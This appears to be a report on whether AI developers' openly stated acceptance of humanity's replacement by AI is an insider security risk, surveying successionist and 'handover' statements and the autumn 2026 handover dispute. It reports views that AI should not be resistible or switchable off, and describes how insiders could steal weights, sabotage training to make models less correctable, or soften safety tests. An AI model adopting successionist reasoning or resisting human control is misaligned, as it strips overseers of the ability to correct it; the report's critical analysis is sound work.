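# Openly anti-humanist views among AI developers as an insider risk factor

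## What counts as an anti-humanist view, and what is an insider risk?

Some people who build or fund advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that machines may or should replace humanity, or that they would not mind if this happened. Would an employee with such views be a security concern at a company building such machines, and does anyone treat these views as one?

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity, even if humans die out. Technologists have held it for at least a decade. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) reproduces a press account of a 2015 party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. This report concerns such views at frontier AI companies, the few firms (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them) that train the most capable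 models. Personnel security, a much older field, deals with the harm that trusted staff might do, but it has had little contact with these companies. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on AI systems as possible insiders, observes that AI experts mostly do not think about insider risk. It also acknowledges that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

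### Six attitudes to replacement

People who say "AI will replace us" may dread that outcome or hope for it. The debate includes at least six different attitudes.

| Attitude | What a holder might say | Anti-humanist? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting replacement | "AI will probably push us aside, and I wish it wouldn't." | No |
| Indifference to replacement | "People or machines in a thousand years' time, it's all the same to me." | Yes |
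| Accepting a good enough successor | "If it really were wiser than us, we ought to step aside." | Yes |
| Wanting replacement regardless | "We've had our turn, and whatever AI comes next should have the planet." | Yes |
| Favouring handover | "People should live on in comfort while AI takes the big decisions." | No |
| Wanting to merge with machines | "I want to upload my mind and go along with them." | No |

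Someone holds an "anti-humanist" view if they are indifferent to humans being replaced, accept it provided the successor is good enough, or want it whatever the successor is like. In all three cases, they do not treat human survival as something to defend for its own sake.

Critics chose the label, and many of the people they apply it to reject it. Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again*, for instance, accuses tech culture of making contempt for humanity "feel enlightened", and uses "anti-humanism" for the mood of a reader who wrote in to say "I'm disgusted to be a human." On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* Fortune (2023) summarised as a call for sceptics to step aside, wrote there that the "techno-capital machine" is "not anti-human" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Nor do critics all use the word for the same people. In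 a symposium in the magazine *Commonweal*, Meilaender, Haught and colleagues discuss the writer Adam Kirsch, whose "Anthropocene antihumanism" is the outlook of radical environmentalists who condemn technology. (Academic "antihumanism", a strand of French philosophy that doubts there is a universal human nature or a self-governing subject, is unrelated.)

The lines between the six attitudes are blurred in places, as with prediction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to rule over everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," the employee told Teslo, but he could see no other option. Under the table's definitions, this is only a prediction. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses a broader definition, which counts as successionist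 any ideology that presents replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable outcome". This suits Kulveit's aim of explaining how people escape their distress about AI, since believing that replacement can't be stopped serves that purpose as well as believing that it shouldn't be. But the definition is a poor way to sort employees, because someone who expects replacement and dreads it may be the most careful person at the lab.

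Indifference is easiest to see in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that favours developing AI as fast as possible. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, traces life and intelligence back to thermodynamics. The text's best-known line, as quoted in a reader's comment under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone could agree with that line without wanting biological life to end, and could still hope that their grandchildren do well.

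Acceptance on condition is also called the "worthy successor" view, a term coined by the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the opening of WIRED's 2025 report on a symposium he held in San Francisco. There he defined the aim of advanced AI as a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Read strictly, the definition is about who decides and leaves open whether any humans are still alive, which puts it close to handover. Faggella's invitation partly resolved the ambiguity by describing the event as being about "posthuman transition", not AI that serves forever as a tool. The condition also matters a great deal, because someone who thinks the next model is worthy might have a reason to do something unusual at work tomorrow, while someone who expects no worthy machine for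 a century has none. A weaker version of the view hardly belongs under the label. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* allows that if human extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to leave a worthy AI behind, but rejects choosing the AI over our own descendants because it would be "better".

Handover means that humans survive but deliberately give AI the power to direct society. Teslo describes the result as a civilisation in which people are comfortably maintained but no longer in charge, and distinguishes it from the views of those who welcome extinction. Handover falls outside this report's definition of "anti-humanist" because its supporters want people to live, and usually to live well. An employee who favours it could still be a security problem, since they might give a system more power than the company had agreed to. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's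 chief executive, rejected the idea that he or his company supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that support was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Critics may argue from such inferences, but an employer who judged staff by them would soon be punishing people for opinions they deny holding. That is a good reason to consider only views that people state openly.

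### Torres's objection to "successionism"

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that journalists who write only about successionists leave readers believing that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants the human species to end. Torres calls the wider outlook TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that begins with transhumanism (the view that humans should use technology to change their own bodies and minds, possibly beyond recognition) and ends with longtermism. Most people who hold this outlook, Torres writes, also expect "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, but they want to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Successionists would instead build independent AIs that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres sees this as a disagreement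 within one camp about which kind of extinction is best.

Torres anticipates the objection that someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear, and calls this the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view". Torres grants that coexistence is possible in theory but calls it "totally implausible" in practice, because far superior beings running the world would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would contribute nothing and use up resources. This may be right as a forecast, but it is weaker as a claim about what people want. Someone who hopes for coexistence but is wrong about the odds has misjudged the future, which is different from not caring whether humans survive. Torres also concedes that Amodei, one of the article's examples, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

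Others see a moral difference between views that Torres treats as closely related. *Why I am not a successionist* compares gradual change in our own lineage to our evolution from chimps. It compares replacement by AI to a scenario in which chimps farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over.

The distinctions also matter for security because these views imply different attitudes to a company's safety work. A person who hopes to merge with a superintelligence needs one that does what people want and keeps them alive long enough to merge. As Torres says, the plan depends on an "aligned" system, one whose goals match those of its makers, so that person has a selfish interest in the safety work. Successionists, as defined by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Torres quotes, think it wrong to suppress the machines or even to align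 them with human values. Frontier AI companies employ people to work on alignment, so a committed successionist on the staff may disagree with the purpose of the job. Torres is still right that someone who watches only for successionists will miss other routes to the end of the species, so merging has its own row in the table.

### Insiders, insider risk and risk factors

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors and maintenance workers as well as the chief scientist. Martin and Mercer use the word for a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The neutral sense is better for a question about opinions, because calling an employee an insider in the other sense already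 accuses them of wrongdoing. Here, an insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or premises, and insider risk is the chance that an insider uses that access to cause harm, on purpose or not.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reviews the US government's definitions of insider risk in order to extend them to AI models. It finds that none requires malice: harm counts "even if the insider believes their actions are righteous or harmless". An employee who released a model to the world because they believed it would be good for the cosmos would meet these definitions. CISA's account of motive fits that employee less well. It describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance, and its typical case is someone who wants to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. CISA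 places political and social aims under terrorism, which it defines as violence or the threat of it, so a quiet theft on principle has no obvious place in the scheme.

Insiders cause harm in several ways, and a company guards against each differently. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, like a researcher who copies a model to an unprotected server to finish an experiment over the weekend. CISA lists accidents separately, such as mistyping an email address, and says that organisations can reduce them but never prevent them all. Malicious insiders intend to do damage or steal. Manipulated insiders act for an outsider who has tricked, recruited or coerced them, and some never find out that they were used. Martin and Mercer consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

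Manipulation has had more official attention lately. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new material on AI covers outsiders' use of it to manipulate or deceive employees. One security executive told SecureWorld that an insider may be "completely unaware that they are helping an attacker".

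Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turned after they had joined, and that people who take a job already intending harm are less common. A candidate's beliefs at the interview are therefore only part of what an employer would need to know.

A risk factor is a trait found more often among people who later cause harm than among people who do not. It need not be the cause. Grey hair is a risk factor for heart attacks because both become more common with age, but dyeing it does not lower the risk. A risk factor can also be nearly useless for judging one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in 10,000 does serious deliberate harm in a given year, and that employees with a certain belief are three times as likely to do so. Then 9,997 of every 10,000 employees with that belief would still do no such harm that year.

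### What staff at a frontier AI company can reach

The most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, or train it further until its safeguards are gone. Once a copy is out, the company cannot get it back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

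Training gives an insider a less visible opportunity for sabotage. Engineers choose the data and write the code that scores a model's answers, and those scores shape how the model behaves. Someone who altered the data or the scoring code could make a model less willing to accept correction, and a colleague who found the change might well mistake it for an ordinary bug. In CISA's terms this would be virtual sabotage, though the guide's example, deleting code to stop operations, is much easier to notice.

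Before a model is released, staff run safety tests to try to draw out its dangerous abilities and check how it behaves when given a chance to misbehave. A tester could also do harm without breaking into anything, by running the easy version of a test or leaving an awkward result out of the summary that managers read.

Access to all of this varies by role. A recruiter has none of it, a research engineer may be able to change a training run but not copy the weights, and administrators of the computing clusters may be able to do both. As Martin and Mercer note, insiders also typically acquire more access than their role gave them.

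Standard definitions of insider threat are harder to apply to the handful of executives and board members who make release decisions. CISA's general definition concerns harm to the organisation. But a chief executive who did not care whether humanity survived might release a dangerous model over the safety team's objections. The executive would be using authority granted by the organisation, which might profit from the release, and the people harmed would be outside it.

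## What have AI developers said in public about humans being replaced?

The executive in that example is imaginary, but some real heads of companies are on record as accepting the replacement of humans. So are some professors, entrepreneurs and essayists, some of whom have probably never had access to an advanced AI model. Several of the most repeated quotations are second-hand, and their wording changed as one writer copied another, so it matters who heard the original remarks and when.

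### Moravec, de Garis and Schmidhuber

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" would have usurped it, which he did not regard as a disaster. In *Robot* (1999), he called the machines our children and humanity's best long-term hope, and advised people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also hoped that some people would join the machines, and *Mind Children* describes how a robot surgeon might transfer a patient's mind into a computer. Moravec therefore held two of the six attitudes, accepting a worthy heir and wanting to merge with it.

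Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains at institutes in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the prospect of "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people, would split humanity into "Cosmists", who would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them. He expected the two sides to fight a war that killed billions, with the Terrans striking first because they would believe they were saving the species. De Garis placed himself, with misgivings, among the Cosmists.

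Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent a type of neural network later used in speech recognition, has talked calmly about the same future. He expects advanced AIs to move into space, where most of the resources are, and lose interest in humans. "They will pay as much attention to us as we do to ants," he told the *Guardian* in 2017. This is a prediction, but a listener could fairly ask whether he is so untroubled by it because he is indifferent to what happens to humans.

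### Page's argument with Musk

Larry Page's remark that Musk was a "specieist" is probably the most quoted statement in this debate, but it comes from accounts by people who were there, not from Page himself. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that Page called him that when Musk asked whether humanity would be all right, and that he accepted the label. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described a debate between the two men in his book *Life 3.0*.

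Sources differ on when Musk and Larry Page had this conversation. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, as most accounts do. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk says the two argued at a birthday party in 2013. They may well have had the argument more than once.

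The wording of Page's remarks has also changed in retelling. Tegmark summarized Page's position as the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and the phrase has since been attributed to Page himself. *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's introduction in Obsolete to an article on AI and extinction, adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Those words seem to come from Isaacson's description of Page's reaction.

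Tegmark called Page's outlook "digital utopianism" and reported that Page believed things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. That belief is quite different from wanting humans dead. The accounts agree on the narrower point that Page saw no good reason to favour humans over machines merely for being human. In this report's terms, he was indifferent to replacement, or perhaps in favour of it.

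Page was also running Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Few people who have expressed successionist views have had more power to act on them. According to Teslo, Musk first got into AI to oppose Page's successionism.

### Sutton, from 2015 to 2025

Richard Sutton has repeatedly stated, under his own name, his views on humans being replaced for a decade. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it for good results, and in March 2025 he received the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

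In a public talk in 2015, which Obsolete quotes, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone. He then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He was a professor at the University of Alberta at the time. Two years later DeepMind, a frontier AI company, gave him a senior research post as one of the leaders of its new laboratory in Edmonton.

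By July 2023 he had left DeepMind. In a talk prepared for a conference in Shanghai, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He went further than the 2015 question by telling people what to do. Taken literally, he was advising against the kind of work that safety teams at AI companies exist to do.

Sutton's most careful statement appears in David Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to extracts reproduced on Slashdot, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" on the condition that it was "really true" that humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He also objected to the assumption that people should be able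 to switch AIs off, and asked whether a parent would want an off button for a child.

The condition that humans be holding the universe back moves Sutton from indifference towards accepting a good enough successor. It would be hard to satisfy, since nobody has proposed a way to show that it is true. Landymore finds the whole outlook alarming but points out that Sutton does not make the decisions at a big technology company or design its models.

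Price's essay also quotes Faggella, who coined the term "worthy successor", as saying that the centre of all moral value until the end of the universe will not be "opposable thumbs".

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, disagrees with this view. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention Page or Sutton, but it is incompatible with the advice Sutton gave two months later. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems without goals of their own. He would prefer systems with no desire to resist the human control that Sutton worries we will impose.

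### Verdon's pseudonym and Musk's bootloader

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, co-founded effective accelerationism under the name "Beff Jezos". He and another pseudonymous writer, "bayeslord", published its founding text in July 2022, including the line about having no allegiance to life's biological substrate. Verdon was running a chip startup, Extropic, when *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. Until then, an employer who searched for Verdon's name would have found nothing about the movement he had co-founded. Any company that relied on public statements to learn what its staff believed would have the same trouble with an employee who was careful to hide their views.

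Musk's case is the hardest to classify, because he has used the same metaphor, humans as a bootloader for superintelligence, to express opposite feelings. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has little left to do. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was looking increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that propagating superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 5.6 million views when Torres copied it.

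Many readers took this to mean that Musk had changed sides. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". Five days later, Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, wrote that Musk had claimed "we are building a successor species", and asked two supporters of rapid AI development whether they agreed. Teslo said more cautiously that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". In *AI*, a newsletter article on the handover debate, Parekh (2026) describes Musk as "resigned" and says that in 2015 he feared humans would end up as AI's pet Labrador, but now accepts it.

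The post does not mention humans dying out, and a bootloader stays in the machine after it has run. Musk has also backed technology to add computing power to the human brain so that people can keep an advantage over AI, which is closer to merging with AI than to stepping aside for it. But in 2014 he hoped that humanity was more than a bootloader, and in 2026 he described what success would look like for one. He seems to accept a successor now, though a single sentence on social media is weak evidence of anyone's considered view. He wrote the post as head of SpaceX, which trains the Grok models and has one of the world's largest AI data centres.

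Ginevra Lily Davis uses the same image in "The Silicon Man", an essay in the magazine *Arena*. She proposes that humans evolved "to mine the silicon" and that our purpose might be to create our successors. Teslo calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome extinction.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

Most of the argument in the autumn of 2026 was about handover rather than replacement. It drew in more senior people than successionism ever had, and several of them denied wanting a handover.

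Teslo published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She had expected the people building AI to have a clear idea of the good future that would justify the risks. Instead, she heard a hopeful scenario in which a benevolent machine would look after everyone. She asked what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would get to consent to it.

She was partly answering Scott Alexander, an essayist influential among AI researchers, who had published a defence of the idea, "Against Against Handover", in October. In Parekh's summary, Alexander distinguishes two views. A successionist thinks AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, which almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes. A "handoverist" puts human interests first but thinks that AIs in positions of control may serve them best, provided their goals match ours.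 Alexander finds this second view plausible.

He sketches five versions, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". Teslo thinks he prefers the one called "God", in which humans first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI shares their values and then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI shares human values. Her objection is serious because the case for handover depends on a test that does not yet exist, and a bad result that went unnoticed could be irreversible.

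Torres goes further and calls Alexander a "pro-extinctionist". The evidence includes an open letter in which Alexander told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". That sentence shows that Alexander wants superintelligence built, but not that he would accept human extinction, and his own definitions suggest that he would not.

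Torres and Teslo both discuss *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan for a handover, whose co-authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the plan, people willingly give power to AIs they have come to see as virtuous.

On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone who thinks about AI to learn the word "handoverism". Two days later OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser. Ball adapted it from a lecture he had given at Harvard in October and said that the views were his own and not necessarily his employer's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told the audience the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take growing control of companies and governments.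 He said this consensus existed "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agreed that it was good.

Ball said that he despised this consensus. He also doubted its timetable, arguing that its adherents had a poor record as forecasters. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

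Some of the people he was describing objected. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, disavowed the supposed consensus in a post on X. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that humans should keep control and suggested using AI to monitor AI. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee "roon" wrote that it was easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations "converge to bringing it about faster" whatever their original goals.

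Leaders at rival companies also objected. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference. He also said in November that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

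On 25 November, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

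The report then listed things that Amodei himself had said:

- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would "be ordering humans or other AI systems around".
- In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".
- In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026 he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

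He had also said that there would be many cases where people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei responded within hours in a post, writing that he did not think people should "surrender human free will" to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He called the suggestion "absurd" and said that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that an efficient machine would no more justify giving up self-government than an efficient autocracy would. Axios told *Newsweek* that it stood by its story.

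Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused an AI governing society with an AI doing a job from start to finish. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, his examples of such jobs were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He wrote that fully automating them was "clearly desirable in many cases", but that some uses, such as AI building its own successors without supervision, might need to slow down or stop. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

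Amodei's distinction fits some of the quotations better than others. Turning over "life-critical" decisions could easily mean letting a computer drive, and self-driving cars are Mills's example for the general argument. An economy in which AIs decide what to reward in people is much closer to government, though Amodei offered it as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address these earlier remarks.

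Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. He traced the "god in a box" slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought that talk of "top AI executives" pushing back was largely an OpenAI talking point. Williams did not believe the denial, partly because of what Anthropic's other leaders have said. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

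Everyone in this exchange had something to gain. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the week before, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it for customers and staff. Their statements may still be true, but the public can learn very little about how a company will behave from its chief executive saying that humans must stay in charge. Mowshowitz argues that nobody has a workable plan for building superintelligence without ending in some sort of handover, and that the companies mostly avoid saying so. If he is right, leaders who sincerely oppose handover may still be working towards it.

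### What the speakers could reach

The table sets each statement beside the speaker's position when they made it. Where a speaker rejected handover or replacement, it says so.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Attitude | Job and access at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | "bow out when we can no longer contribute" | Accepting a good enough successor; also merging | University roboticist; frontier AI companies did not exist |
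| Hugo de Garis | 2005 | "Cosmists" (his own side) | Accepting a successor, with misgivings | Academic researcher; none |
| Larry Page | 2015, as others report it | "specieist" | Indifference, or wanting replacement | Chief executive of Google; authority over all its AI work |
| Richard Sutton | 2015 | "Is it so bad" | Indifference | Professor; joined DeepMind two years later |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2017 | "as much attention to us as we do to ants" | Predicting replacement | Head of a Swiss research institute; none known |
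| Guillaume Verdon | 2022 | "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" | Indifference | Physicist and entrepreneur; none known |
| Richard Sutton | 2023 | "we should not resist succession" | Accepting or wanting replacement | Professor; had left DeepMind |
| Richard Sutton | 2025 | "I think it would be OK" | Accepting a good enough successor | Professor and researcher at a small startup |
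| Daniel Faggella | 2025 | "worthy successor" | Accepting a good enough successor | Entrepreneur; none known |
| Tom Brown | 2025 | "handoff" | Expects handover; support unclear | Co-founder of Anthropic; senior access |
| Elon Musk | October 2026 | "a great success condition" | Disputed; probably accepting a successor | Head of SpaceX; authority over its AI work |
| Scott Alexander | October 2026 | "arrange the world as you see fit" | Favouring handover, on conditions | Essayist; none known |
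| Dean Ball | October 2026 | "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy" | None; opposes handover | OpenAI executive working on policy |
| Sam Altman | November 2026 | "terrible idea" | None; opposes handover | Chief executive of OpenAI; authority over its AI work |
| Alexandr Wang | November 2026 | "we should not be okay" | None; opposes handover | Head of AI at Meta; authority over its AI work |
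| Dario Amodei | November 2026 | "it's absurd to suggest that I do" | None, by his own account | Chief executive of Anthropic; authority over its AI work |

Seven of these people have expressed an anti-humanist view as defined here, if Musk's post counts. Moravec, de Garis and Sutton were academics, and Verdon and Faggella were entrepreneurs outside the frontier companies. Only Page and Musk controlled a company that trained leading AI systems. Page is quoted second-hand, and people read Musk's post in different ways.

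None of the seven people in the table was an ordinary employee with access to model weights or training runs when they spoke. The table leaves out the best-known case of such an employee, an engineer at Musk's company xAI who lost his job in 2025 after posting views of this kind.

People who do have such access usually mention the end of humanity as a forecast or a warning. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies before then. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, thought solar panels and data centres would probably cover the planet's entire surface. Obsolete quotes this forecast, then asks where people would live. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, was giving a reason for caution when he wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

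The list is a poor guide to what staff privately think, because speaking out is much riskier for some people than for others. Tenured professors and founders are hard to fire, but a research engineer who mused about human extinction in a newspaper might soon lose their job. Employees with such views have good reason to keep quiet or, like Verdon, to use another name. An employer who searched public statements would therefore tend to find people with no insider access, along with a few leaders who have authority over the employer.

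## Why do some developers accept replacement, and what would their reasons justify?

People who think AI should replace humanity reach that view by at least four arguments. These arguments rest on different premises and give an employee different reasons to act, or none, so two employees who share the view could still disagree about what to do at work.

### "The universe favours greater intelligence"

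Richard Sutton set out this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

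Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but a critic could dispute some of them. Governments have sometimes restricted a technology without first agreeing on how to run the world, as they did in 1987 with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The fourth step is also questionable, since the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would surpass us by more than any genius surpasses other people.

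So far this is only a forecast. Sutton presents it as something to welcome by asking people to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Until now intelligent creatures have come about by copying, and parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Engineers who understood it could change their creations at will, and those creations could design others. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Guillaume Verdon puts his version in more religious terms. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him calling effective accelerationism a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

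Evolution has no goals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is sometimes a bigger brain and sometimes a smaller one. A young sea squirt, for example, has a simple brain while it swims and absorbs most of it after settling on a rock. Even if the universe did drift towards intelligence, nobody would have a duty to help, just as nobody has a duty to hurry the universe towards its probable end as a thin, cold gas. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that what is the case does not by itself imply what ought to be. *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 critique, uses this point to criticise technologists who look to mathematics and physics for their values.

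Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes as a former believer in replacement. He still thinks that machines will surpass people at nearly everything, since no law of physics limits intelligence to what a human body can achieve, but he denies that they should therefore replace us. He also doubts that they will, because nobody would invest in a project to replace humanity. This last argument is less convincing, because Shapiro himself describes how replacement could come about through many small compromises, and an investor would not recognise any of them as such a project.

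Sutton's claim is fairly modest. He told Patel that he encourages people "to think positively" about a change he expects anyway, and that he is open to it partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". This may be a sensible way to face something unavoidable, just as people can make peace with their own deaths without wanting to die sooner.

### "Preferring humans is a prejudice"

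Larry Page's reported jibe at Elon Musk, "specieist", echoes a word from the animal rights movement. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. The argument is that racists give some people's interests less weight because of a trait with no moral importance, and that biology is another such trait. On this view, a digital mind with the same capacities as a human one deserves the same concern, and anyone who favours humans merely for being human makes the racist's mistake. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, gave David Price a hostile account of how this sounds in conversation. He said that some AI researchers regard a preference for people as "a reprehensible mind virus", according to extracts from Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay posted on Slashdot.

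The usual reply is that nothing is valuable unless it is valuable to someone. Sigal Samuel makes this argument in Vox, writing that no cosmic authority assigns worth and that "we're valuable to us". *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. It relies instead on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's own family. Few people would let a stranger sterilise their relatives to make room for a kinder and cleverer family.

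Successionists have a good answer to part of this, which is that a natural preference isn't necessarily justified. One reader replied to the essay that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Racists have also called their preferences natural. Another reader, responding to *Alignment and succession*, rejected the idea that distant descendants are "us", and felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs.

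*Alignment and succession* defends what it calls "territoriality", the right to protect oneself and one's descendants without proving that they are the best use of the available atoms. A critic in the comments asked why AI company founders could not claim the same right for their businesses, or an AI for the whole universe. That objection defeats an unlimited right to pursue one's own aims, but it is much weaker against a right not to be killed or pushed aside, because founders, AIs and everyone else could hold that right at once.

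More basically, the comparison with racism does not justify replacement. People who reject racism conclude that everyone's interests count equally, not that one race should make way for another. If digital minds matter as much as we do, we should treat them decently and expect the same from them. To justify human extinction, a successionist has to claim that digital minds would matter more than we do.

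### "A successor could be worth far more than we are"

In a talk at a New York symposium in September 2025, which Vox reported, Daniel Faggella compared consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, but that humanity may not be its best carrier. If an AI could spread consciousness much further, and experience kinds of bliss and value that we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it.

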